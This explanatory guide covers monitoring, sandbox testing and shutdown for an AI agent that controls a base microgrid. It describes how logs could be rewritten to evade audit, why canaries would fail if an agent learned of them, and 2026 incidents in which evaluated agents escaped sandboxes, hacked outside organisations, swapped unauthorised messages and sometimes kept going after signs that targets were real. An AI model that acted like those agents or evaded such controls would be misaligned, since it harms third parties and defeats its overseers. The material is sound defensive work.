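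| 1 | 18:00, agent proposes 60% for Generator 4 | a41c |
| 2 | 18:03, harness account opens settings file for writing | 7be2 |
| 3 | 18:05, agent proposes 66% for Generator 4 | d90f |

Suppose somebody changes "writing" in entry 2 to "reading". An auditor recalculates the chain and gets a41c for entry 1, as expected. Entry 2 now gives 15c8, which doesn't match the stored 7be2, so the auditor knows somebody has changed the entry or its hash.

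The person could also replace the stored 7be2 with 15c8. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would fail, because H(15c8, m(3)) gives 62ab instead of d90f.

If the person replaces d90f with 62ab as well, the whole chain passes. The formula is public and uses no secret, so anyone who can edit every entry can also recalculate every hash. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the last hash with a copy of d90f stored on another machine. The same comparison shows whether entries were deleted from the end. If somebody deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but its last hash is 7be2 instead of d90f.

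The team could send the latest hash and the number of entries to a third machine every minute. Neither the agent's administrators nor the log server's should control that machine. At a million entries a day, someone could still rewrite the roughly 700 entries made since the last copy, so immediate forwarding is still important. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a day's hashes would take up about 46 kilobytes.

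A readiness questionnaire from SANS, a security training company, asks whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files or could say only that it had found no sign of tampering. For practical purposes, a matching hash on a protected machine proves that nobody has tampered with any entry up to that point. Restoring an altered entry requires a second copy of the log. The hash also can't show that an entry was true in the first place, since a false record gets a valid hash too.

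### Canaries and silent monitors

The fake key in the sandbox is a canary, a decoy that no legitimate task uses. A file or a database record can also serve as a canary. The Vanguard USA reports that the October guidance suggests placing canaries where they would reveal an agent that has gained access outside its intended bounds.

The microgrid team could add a fake sensor to the database, outside the 400 points the agent may read. It could also put a decoy settings file on the host, where nothing in the microVM should be able to open it, and reserve a network address that no approved program contacts. Each of these canaries sits behind a different boundary, so an access to any one of them shows which boundary failed.

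Canaries produce few false alarms, but a backup program that reads every file will trigger one by reading the decoy, unless the team excludes the decoy from backups or exempts that program. A canary also can't detect misuse of permitted access, such as an agent draining a battery within its limits. The agent's notes and documents shouldn't mention the canaries, because a model that has read about a decoy may avoid it.

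A monitor may be silent because nothing has happened or because it has stopped working. Each monitor can send a short message, called a heartbeat, every minute to another machine, which can raise an alarm when three in a row are missing. But a heartbeat confirms only that the part of the monitor sending it is running, so an audit program could keep sending heartbeats after somebody had deleted all its rules.

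A better test would cover the whole path by having a test account try to open a canary file once an hour and checking that the alarm reaches the duty engineer's screen within a minute. The team can also count records. If the agent runs 288 times a day and makes one reading and one submission each time, the harness should record 576 tool calls. If it recorded only 570, the controller's own count would help to show whether the agent missed three runs or the log lost six entries.

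Operators also need to decide beforehand what happens when a monitor fails. The October practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA. The microgrid already stops accepting proposals when its log writer fails. For a less essential monitor, such as an AI model that reads the agent's transcripts, the team might let the agent keep running for an hour, since the controller's range checks would still work.

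The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain exploits aimed at the monitor that reads it. An AI monitor is as vulnerable to prompt injection as the agent, so the team should allow it only to raise an alarm. In an ordinary log viewer, a line break in the agent's text can mislead people by making the next words look like a new entry. The harness can prevent this by storing entries in a format that marks where each field begins and ends.

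### A million events and ten violations

Suppose the base's logs contain 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are violations. A detector flags 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events. Even with these low error rates, only about 10 of its roughly 1,010 daily alerts would be real.

Precision is the share of alerts that are real. If N is the number of events, V the number of violations, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

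precision = dV / (dV + f(N − V)) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 999.99) ≈ 1%

The detector would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day and 10 true ones. Harmless events outnumber violations by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than true ones. This is the base-rate problem, which Stefan Axelsson applied to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

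A higher detection rate would barely improve precision, which would still be about 1 per cent with perfect detection. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. The last column assumes that an analyst spends five minutes on each alert.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% | 9 hours |
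| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Axelsson reached a similar conclusion with slightly different numbers. He assumed 20 intrusion records in a million and found that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of around 0.001 per cent for two-thirds of its alerts to be real.

Few bases could provide enough analysts for the workload in the first row. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* cites a report by ExtraHop, a security company, which found that analysts spend 68 per cent of their day reacting to alerts and gathering data. That is about five and a half hours of an eight-hour shift, so 84 hours of checking would take 16 analysts every day. In the last row, one analyst could spend 15 minutes on each of the 20 alerts, but somebody would still have to be available at night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five employees, because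 a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40.

The team can lower the false-alarm rate by writing rules for things that should never happen. For example, the harness's account should never write to its own settings, so almost every alert from a rule that flags such writes deserves attention. A rule that flags "unusual activity" will go off whenever a technician visits. Precise rules are easier to write for the microgrid agent than for an office network because the agent follows a routine, while people in an office do something different every day.

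The team could also require two signs before sending an alert, such as a new process and an unexpected connection. If the first check wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless events and the second 1 per cent, the two together would flag 0.001 per cent, provided their errors were independent. The errors often aren't independent, because a software update can cause both signs at once.

Stricter rules for flagging records miss more violations, but this may matter less than it seems because one intrusion often leaves several records. If it leaves ten and the detector has an independent 60 per cent chance of flagging each, the chance of missing all ten is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. A violation that leaves only one record would still have a 40 per cent chance of going undetected.

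Staff should therefore also review some records that set off no alert. If 1 per cent of the agent's rounds contain an odd action that no rule covers, reading 100 random rounds gives a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Random reading helps find common problems that nobody had thought of, but a reviewer could read for years without finding a rare one. The person who runs the agent shouldn't review its log. The reviewer should record which rounds they read and what they found so that an auditor can check the review.

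### Two organisations, one red team

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two tests that show what a flood of false alerts can do. Its red team attacked two infrastructure organisations at their request: a government services body, which CISA calls Organization A, and a water utility, which it calls Organization B. The tests took place at the same time and used nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

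At Organization A, the red team reached workstations, sensitive business systems and cloud services, and nobody stopped it. Paganini (2026) writes in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that the organisation learned of the breach only when CISA reported it. Its monitoring tools had produced alerts, but Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles alerts, didn't respond to the low- and medium-severity warnings it received. Thousands of false positives, some with higher severity ratings, had obscured these warnings.

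The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports other problems at the organisation. It had several SOCs and several monitoring tools, but no SOC could see what the others saw. Analysts had no procedure for escalating an alert and little authority to act on one. They dismissed one real alert as false because they couldn't find out who owned the server, which a good inventory would have shown. The red team was also reading the SOC's email to check whether anyone had noticed, so responders need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the network they are investigating.

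At Organization B, the security operations center (SOC) isolated three affected workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The alert it acted on was rated only medium severity, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), so a high severity rating doesn't explain the faster response.

CISA then wanted to know what would have happened if the SOC had missed the attack, so staff who knew about the test gave the red team access to another machine. From there the team gained control of the domain, the central directory of accounts that the organisation's Windows machines rely on. It also reached a server in the buffer network next to the OT systems. That server couldn't connect to the internet, and the defenders detected the activity and isolated the server. The red team didn't enter the OT systems.

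Organization B was therefore much better at detecting the attack than it would have been at resisting one it had missed. The red team gained control of the domain in both organisations, so it could probably also have reached a log server that used the same domain accounts. This is a strong reason to give the microgrid's log server separate accounts.

Starks reports that both organisations had also underestimated the risks of their cloud services. They had no process for cancelling stolen tokens, and they didn't use a Microsoft feature that restricts when and from where a program's account can log in. IntelFusions adds that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use this restriction. AI agents log in through accounts of this kind, so an operator who runs agents in the cloud should probably start with this restriction.

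It is harder to say which difference mattered most. A strategist at Sysdig, a security company, told IT Pro that the gap "had nothing to do with tools or maturity" and that Organization B knew what normal activity looked like. The evidence supports the point about normal activity, but ruling out tools goes too far, since Organization A's tools had no shared view. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CISA's own lessons cover baselines and alert filtering, internal divisions, and cloud controls. With only two organizations, one of which had all these problems at once, nobody can separate the effect of too many alerts from that of too little authority.

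The microgrid team can easily settle who may stop the agent and when. The duty engineer can already stop it alone, and a written rule could make clear that one credible alert is enough reason to do so. A mistaken suspension would only make the base somewhat less efficient for an hour or two.

### What ordinary monitoring misses in an AI system

An agent can do harm while using its own account, an approved program and a permitted connection. Suppose a faulty sensor reports Battery 7 as full when it is nearly empty, and the agent proposes drawing heavily on it. The host, network and identity records would all look normal. Staff would have to compare the reading in the agent's prompt with a separate measurement to find the cause.

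According to ExecutiveGov's coverage of NIST IR 8621, the report on NIST's May workshop, ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by an agent. Participants proposed "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of how the model arrived at an action. They also noted that an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. The team therefore has to save each output when the system produces it.

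It isn't clear how much the model's reasoning will reveal. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can check that text for signs of trouble. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) cites research in which such monitoring showed early promise but needed more work, and warnings that a model might behave well only when it detects monitoring. For the microgrid, the most useful statements are ones staff can check. If the model writes that Battery 7 is at 80 per cent and an independent meter shows 35, staff have found a problem without having to decide whether the text describes the model's real reasoning.

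Poor records can also lead operators to overreact. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, warns that when operators can't see why an AI acted or how far an incident extends, they may suspend far more of the system than necessary. With numbered rounds and saved prompts, the microgrid team could check which proposals used the faulty reading and keep the base's other agents running.

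Rao and colleagues' report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on three 2025 workshops and a review of 87 papers. The workshops included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described logs scattered across many machines, and one of the reviewed papers points out that delays between machines make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. Other participants worried that human reviewers can't keep up with fast systems and that thorough monitoring costs too much. One said it was unclear what to do with an anomaly after detecting it. Organization A's analysts had much the same difficulty.

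These are experts' accounts of their difficulties, and the report doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. It does show that operational monitoring, the category that includes infrastructure and its logs, made up one of the smaller shares of both the workshop comments and the literature. New guidance may take a while, since MeriTalk reports that NIST may update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover AI but has set no deadline.

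Gradual change is particularly hard to detect. Rao and colleagues report that operators struggle to set baselines and thresholds, partly because they often get the correct answers late or not at all. The microgrid team has an easier task because the controller already compares the total of the agent's proposals with measured demand. If the difference is normally 2 per cent, an alarm could go off when the weekly average reaches 4 per cent.

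That alarm would fail if the software kept resetting "normal" to the average of the past week. An error that grew by 0.1 percentage points a day would rise from 2 to 5 per cent in a month, yet each week's average would be only 0.7 points above the one before. Saul advises teams to work out in advance what drift looks like and where a compromise could be mistaken for normal behaviour. The microgrid team should keep the 2 per cent figure fixed until two people have examined the reason for changing it and approved a new figure.

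## Testing the boundary, and how it failed in 2026

Logs show what crossed a boundary, but months may pass before anything tries its weakest point. An acceptance test deliberately probes that point before the system controls anything and again after each change. In 2026, agents at several large AI companies connected to outside systems that their developers believed they couldn't reach, and in some cases a simple test would have revealed the gap.

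### An acceptance test for the microgrid

The tester works on the replica, inside the sandbox and under the agent's own account, because a test from an administrator's account would show only what an administrator can do. The tester runs a short program that makes requests the boundary should refuse, then compares the results with the written design.

| What to confirm | What the tester tries | Pass |
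|---|---|---|
| Forbidden files stay closed | Open the host's settings, the audit log and the decoy file; write to the read-only image | The system refuses every attempt |
| Forbidden addresses stay out of reach | Connect to an internet address, the log server and a generator's controller | Only the three approved destinations answer |
| Forbidden functions fail | Ask the kernel to load a new component or inspect another process | The kernel refuses both |
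| Set-point limits hold | With Generator 4 at 85 per cent, propose 90 and then 91 | The controller accepts 90 and rejects 91 |
| Monitors raise an alarm | Repeat a forbidden attempt without warning the duty engineer | The alert arrives within a minute and the engineer suspends the agent |
| A stopped process stays stopped | Stop the harness, wait, then restart the server | Nothing starts until somebody restarts it on purpose |

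A failed connection doesn't always mean the boundary works. If the target was switched off, the connection would fail even without a firewall, so the tester first makes the same request from an ordinary machine, where it should succeed. The tester also has to try the permitted actions, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass every refusal test.

For the last row, the wait must be longer than the gap between scheduled starts. Ten minutes without activity rules out the harness's five-minute timer but not a nightly job. A full day on the replica covers nightly jobs, but for monthly jobs the tester has to rely on the inventory.

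A fixed test program tries only what its programmers thought to include. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to have the model look for weaknesses too. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet access, and ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies' October practices also recommend both human and AI testers, but AI testers only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems, which rules out using them on a server connected to real generators.

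### Who runs the test, and how often

People who build a sandbox tend to test the routes they remembered to close. Someone else should therefore choose and run the tests, and the October practices recommend independent outside auditors. A base could borrow security staff from another base. The authorising official, not the vendor, should set the scope, and the testers should be free to add their own tests.

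Anthropic asks its partners to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation (a test of what a model can do). The microgrid could go further with little extra work, because the host already starts a new microVM for each cycle. A small program could try five forbidden connections before the agent starts, and the host would cancel the cycle if any succeeded.

The full test, including the alarm and the stop, is too disruptive to run that often. The team should repeat it after any change to the model, harness, image, kernel, network rules or controller limits. A monthly repeat is also worthwhile, because someone may change a firewall elsewhere on the base without telling the team.

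### What 300 clean cycles prove

One good attempt shows whether an address is reachable, and the result holds until something changes. The agent's behaviour varies from one cycle to the next, so the team also runs the agent on the replica many times and counts violations, meaning actions outside its written limits.

Suppose it completes 300 cycles without one. If p is the chance of a violation in each cycle and the cycles are independent, the chance of n clean cycles is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

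(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 cycles the bound is 1 per cent. The agent runs 288 times a day, so the clean test is still compatible with about 3 violations a day. The true rate may well be zero, but the team has learned only that a rate above 1 per cent would probably have produced at least one violation in the test.

| Clean cycles | Same number in live operation | Violations the result still allows |
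|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 hours | About 3 a day |
| 2,880 | 10 days | About 2 a week |
| 105,120 | 1 year | About 3 a year |
| 315,360 | 3 years | About 1 a year |

A bound of one violation a year therefore needs about 315,000 clean cycles. A replica that starts a new cycle every 40 seconds would take 146 days to run them, and ten replicas would take about 15 days. This is feasible for a simulated microgrid, but the simulated readings have to vary enough. Three hundred consecutive cycles from a mild afternoon are nearly identical, so they provide very little evidence about how the system would behave on a January night.

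If the monitors catch only a share d of violations, the bound rises to 3/(dn). With monitors that catch half, 300 clean cycles are still consistent with up to about 6 violations a day.

Repeating a failed test until it passes defeats the purpose. If the true violation rate is 0.3 per cent, a 300-cycle test will find no violations about 41 per cent of the time. A builder who changed nothing and tried up to three times would have a 79 per cent chance of getting a clean result to show the official. The official should ask for the results of every test, including the failures. After a real repair, the cycle count restarts from zero because the earlier cycles tested a different system.

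### When the agent adapts

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same. This is reasonable for a valve that sticks at random, but much less so for an agent that tries something else when its first attempt fails.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives evidence on when agents go outside their limits. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. During the incident the agents exchanged messages that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An average over all 898 tasks would have hidden this concentration in the hardest ones.

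Suppose one in 1,000 of the microgrid's cycles presents an impossible task, such as keeping every battery above half charge when demand exceeds what the base can generate. If the agent breaks a limit in one in ten of those cycles and never otherwise, a test of 300 randomly chosen cycles would find a violation only 3 per cent of the time, while a test of just 30 impossible cycles would find one 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Anthropic tells its partners to confirm that a task is solvable before a run, because agents often look for another way when it isn't. That is sensible for measuring a model's skill, but a test of the boundary should deliberately include some impossible tasks.

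Runs also aren't independent if information passes between them. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but shared what they had found, so one agent's success could raise the success rate of all the others. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet another way, so even an accurate test on 7 July showing that the old routes were blocked would have been almost useless.

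Each new model has its own p, so the count of clean cycles restarts whenever the model is replaced. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and no number of clean cycles can rule that out. The team should therefore treat 3/n as the minimum risk to plan for, and the controller's fixed limits remain necessary however many clean cycles are recorded.

### Four developers' failures, mostly in the laboratory

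The best-known failures of 2026 happened in training and evaluation systems, not in deployed infrastructure. Most of the models ran with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and many had instructions to break into something, though only into a simulated target. None of them was operating a power supply. The systems they reached, however, were real:

- In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.
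- Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations during evaluations that should have had no internet connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Meta disclosed a breach from the same partner's tests, as The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports.
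- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending obtained non-public files from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Case | Assumed isolation | Actual isolation | Who noticed | Delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No internet; software only through an internal service | The internal service could reach the internet, and many runs shared it | Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI's monitoring on 19 July | 9 days from the breach (11 July) until OpenAI made the connection | Stronger sandboxes, tighter internet limits, more monitoring |
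| Anthropic's evaluations | A simulation with no internet | An open connection, left by a misconfiguration | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts | About three months for the earliest (April to 24 July) | Checks before each evaluation; monitors that can end a run |
| Google and Meta | A closed test run by a partner | Internet access that the test should not have had | The partner told both companies in late July | For Google, over two months until then and about four until it confirmed the breaches publicly | The partner says it fixed all known faults |
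| Medicare portal | Internet access for finding published statistics | The agent could also obtain non-public files | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | Up to 55 days until OpenAI recorded it; 84 until it told the government | More network limits and monitoring; a minister asked for the data to move to a newer platform |

The Hugging Face row makes OpenAI's detection look faster than it was. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. Because staff can trace an alert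 and still let the run continue, the microgrid's alarm test counts as passed only when the duty engineer suspends the agent.

OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what happened. But it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the discovery in May and the decision of 27 June. Their 91-page analysis may be excellent on the week it covers, but the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the earlier decisions.

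### A shared testing partner

Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using tests run by the security company Irregular, and The Business Times reports that some of OpenAI's earlier disclosures came from the same tests. Irregular confirmed that the breaches were all part of one issue. They are therefore better counted as one fault that affected four developers than as failures of four separately built boundaries.

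The failure also complicates the advice to use an outside tester. Irregular was the independent tester but also supplied the environment, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies about internet access. Each seems to have relied on the other for something neither had checked. If a contractor builds the microgrid's replica, someone else should test whether it is isolated.

Anthropic's prompt repeated the misunderstanding by stating that the model had no internet access, so models that reached real systems mostly treated them as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. The microgrid's prompt should do the same, because an instruction still applies after a firewall fails.

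The models also behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. One of Anthropic's models continued, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini stopped in all three of its cases and no public announcement was needed because the safety checks had worked as intended. Google's assessment is generous, because Gemini had already entered three companies' systems. In critical infrastructure, an agent could cut power to a hospital before it stopped.

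In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). By the end of August, it described both kinds of failure and admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

### Why almost nobody noticed

Hugging Face was the exception, disclosing its breach five days after it began and before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

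Developers made most of the discoveries by rereading old records after someone else reported an incident. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found its three incidents by 24 July. In August, OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing earlier runs.

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told the Australian government. According to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first read it about 36 hours later. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that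 the model accessed credentials. But the company's statement of 28 September, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. First reports of an incident are often wrong about its extent, so an operator who receives one should check its own logs before deciding how many passwords to change.

People also disagreed about what had happened at three other Australian bodies whose websites OpenAI's models had used. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said these interactions appeared entirely normal. OpenAI later said that in one of them, agents had used an exposed access key, and that it was unclear how far the information should have been accessible. A test team would have the same argument if it hadn't written down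 beforehand what counts as a violation.

The agent in the Medicare case was supposed to have internet access. So was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when it took unauthorised actions online during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported the incident on 4 August. Checking that the internet was unreachable would not have helped in either case. When an agent may contact any website, the limit is on what it does there, which is far harder to enforce or test than the microgrid's list of three addresses.

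### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic reports three incidents, not six, among the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which were runs of the same evaluation and affected the same organisation.

The rate of 6 in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, can't be used to predict violations on the microgrid. Applied to 105,120 cycles a year, it would give four or five violations annually, but Anthropic's models were trying to break into things, while the microgrid agent is setting generator output. The four related runs also weren't independent. Anthropic selected runs in which the model could have obtained internet access, but didn't report how many had an open connection. If only 600 did, the rate among those would be one in 100.

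The incident rate also depends on which records are counted. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much wider search in which all four cases came from evaluations built by the same partner. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Adding transcripts from other systems lowers the rate without making the faulty environments any safer.

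At least six runs led to unauthorised access, and two companies failed to notice for up to three months, because a model with an open connection usually doesn't need to use it. Testing one connection from inside each environment before the first run would probably have exposed the fault.

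## Stopping the system, repairing it and restarting it

A boundary that has passed its tests can still fail, so an operator has to plan how to stop the agent, repair the system and restart it. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, calls for a recovery plan because layers of defence reduce the risk of an incident but can't remove it.

Repairing a system can take far longer than stopping it. In 2012, when NIST issued the previous edition of its general incident guide, staff usually finished dealing with an incident within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to the current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, SP 800-61r3).

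### The October practices beside the general guide

Practices 5 to 10 of the October 2026 document cover what to do once an agent has acted outside its limits. The table compares National Law Review's and The Vanguard USA's descriptions of these practices with the advice of Nelson and colleagues.

| Practice | October 2026 document | SP 800-61r3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, evidence | Keep weights, environments, logs and refused tool calls; have people verify the key facts | Keep incident data and a record of each step in the investigation, and protect both from alteration |
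| 6, shutdown | Automatically stop affected runs, pause similar agents, cancel credentials, remove ways back in | Consider automatic containment, but let staff choose actions by hand too; remove persistence from every affected machine |
| 7, recovery | Rebuild from verified copies, test every control, record the risk accepted | Check backups before using them, restore essential services in the right order, confirm normal operation |
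| 8, affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target; share timelines and transcripts | Notify affected parties as laws and contracts require |
| 9, government | Make all required reports, then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and NSA | Notify regulators and police under criteria set in advance |
| 10, the public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible | Explain the steps taken to recover and to prevent a repeat |

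The October document covers items that an ordinary computer incident doesn't involve, such as weights and refused tool calls. SP 800-61r3 is more useful on keeping a service running, which matters at least as much for a microgrid. Neither is a regulation, though federal agencies must meet the incident controls in SP 800-53. Civilian agencies also have standard procedures in CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024).

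### Who may stop the agent, and on what signs

Staff who receive an alarm need the authority to act on it. Saul advises drawing up a decision tree for each component before anything goes wrong. It should show what the component does for the organisation, the ways to contain it, what each would cost and who may accept that cost. On the microgrid, the result could be three written rules:

- Software suspends the agent immediately if something opens a canary, if the agent's account tries to write to a core operation, or if the gateway or log writer fails.
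- The duty engineer may suspend it alone on one credible sign, such as a process nobody can explain, a reading that an independent meter contradicts, or a warning from another organisation.
- The base commander, or a named deputy, decides on any step that would cut power to a building.

John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, argues in Security Magazine that a plan should also state what political protection these people have. An engineer who expects blame for a mistaken stop will probably wait until they are certain. The base could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith.

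People outside the organisation need a way to reach the duty engineer with warnings at night. Nelson and colleagues advise taking seriously reports such as a caller's claim that one of the organisation's systems is attacking the caller's. If the system is an AI agent, the claim may well be true, as it was when Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did.

### A stop mechanism that the agent can't change

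A stop button on the harness's own control page would be convenient but unreliable. It works only if the harness, its settings and the server's network connection all work. An agent that can change any of these can disable the button, and a crash could disable it too. Telling the agent to stop is even less reliable, because nothing forces it to follow an instruction in a prompt.

An auditor can check a stop mechanism by listing everything the mechanism needs to work, then everything those things need, and so on. The auditor compares this list with a list of everything the agent can write to, directly or through another program. If any item is on both lists, the mechanism fails the check.

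The microgrid could use a hand switch on the controller's panel. The controller accepts the agent's proposals only while it receives a small electrical signal from the switch. Turning the switch off removes the signal, and so does a cut wire or a failed power supply, so most faults in the mechanism stop the agent. The switch has no network connection, so no program can turn it back on. Turning it off makes the controller ignore the agent and move to its hourly schedule at once, without waiting for three missed rounds, and doesn't cut the power to anything.

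### Why stopping one process or one machine may not be enough

Once the equipment is on its fallback, staff can end the agent's other access. Killing the harness process wouldn't be enough, because the timer would restart it within five minutes. Programs the harness started might also still be running, and a copied token would work from another machine until it expired.

Isolating the whole server stops the timer, but the copied token can still work from another machine. An agent with internet access may also have used accounts elsewhere. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation From AI Safety* notes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agent accessed four accounts on four outside services. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop, held before that incident, discussed containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. In practice,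 staff would list every permission and credential the agent's identity holds and withdraw them all, whichever machine the agent is running on.

Staff should follow these steps in order. First, they should close the network routes, using equipment outside the suspect server. Next, they should stop the credential broker from issuing new tokens, and then cancel the existing ones. Finally, they should change any passwords the agent may have read. If they changed a password while the agent could still read the file that holds it, the agent would get the new one.

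The October practices then call for pausing similar agents and checking whether they took part or have the same weakness. An agent is similar if it shares the weights, the harness version, a credential or a source of data. If the cause turns out to be one wrong number in one settings file, the other agents can soon resume. But nobody is likely to know the cause in the first hour, so it seems reasonable to pause every similar agent that has a tested fallback. If an agent has no tested fallback, an engineer needs to take over its work before it is paused.

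### Twenty-seven minutes of access

Suppose the base hasn't yet adopted 60-second tokens, and its tokens last 15 minutes. An alarm takes 2 minutes to reach the duty engineer, who takes 10 minutes to decide and then tells the broker to issue no more tokens. In the worst case, the agent received its last token just before that moment:

time with access = time to detect + time to decide + remaining life of the token = 2 + 10 + 15 = 27 minutes

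The agent works in five-minute cycles, so 27 minutes covers five of them, or six if the first comes within the first two minutes. Six cycles are enough to move Generator 4 from 30 to 90 per cent of its rated output without exceeding the controller's limit on change.

| Change | Total | Control cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 minutes | 5 or 6 |
| The alarm takes 1 minute instead of 2 | 26 minutes | 5 or 6 |
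| The engineer decides in 2 minutes instead of 10 | 19 minutes | 3 or 4 |
| Tokens last 1 minute instead of 15 | 13 minutes | 2 or 3 |
| The database and queue refuse cancelled tokens at once | 12 minutes | 2 or 3 |
| They refuse them at once, and the engineer decides in 2 minutes | 4 minutes | At most 1 |
| They refuse them at once, and software suspends the agent without waiting | 2 minutes | At most 1 |

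The best single change is to refuse cancelled tokens immediately. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting it after the broker cancels it. To prevent this, the database and the queue must check every request against a current list of cancelled tokens. Tokens that expire after one minute achieve nearly the same result without the list.

The panel switch has the same effect on the generators, because the controller ignores the queue as soon as the engineer turns the switch. The token could still be used to read sensor data for up to 15 minutes, but that is a much smaller problem.

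All these figures assume that somebody notices the problem within two minutes. In the 2026 incidents, detection took days or months. If it takes nine days, cutting 15 minutes from the end makes almost no difference, and the operator should spend the money on monitoring instead.

### Automatic shutdown of a service people depend on

Shutting the system down without waiting for the engineer's decision saves up to ten minutes, during which an agent can take many actions. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. But under the SP 800-53 control *IR-4 Incident Handling*, organisations should consider whether automatic shutdown conflicts with the need to keep operating.

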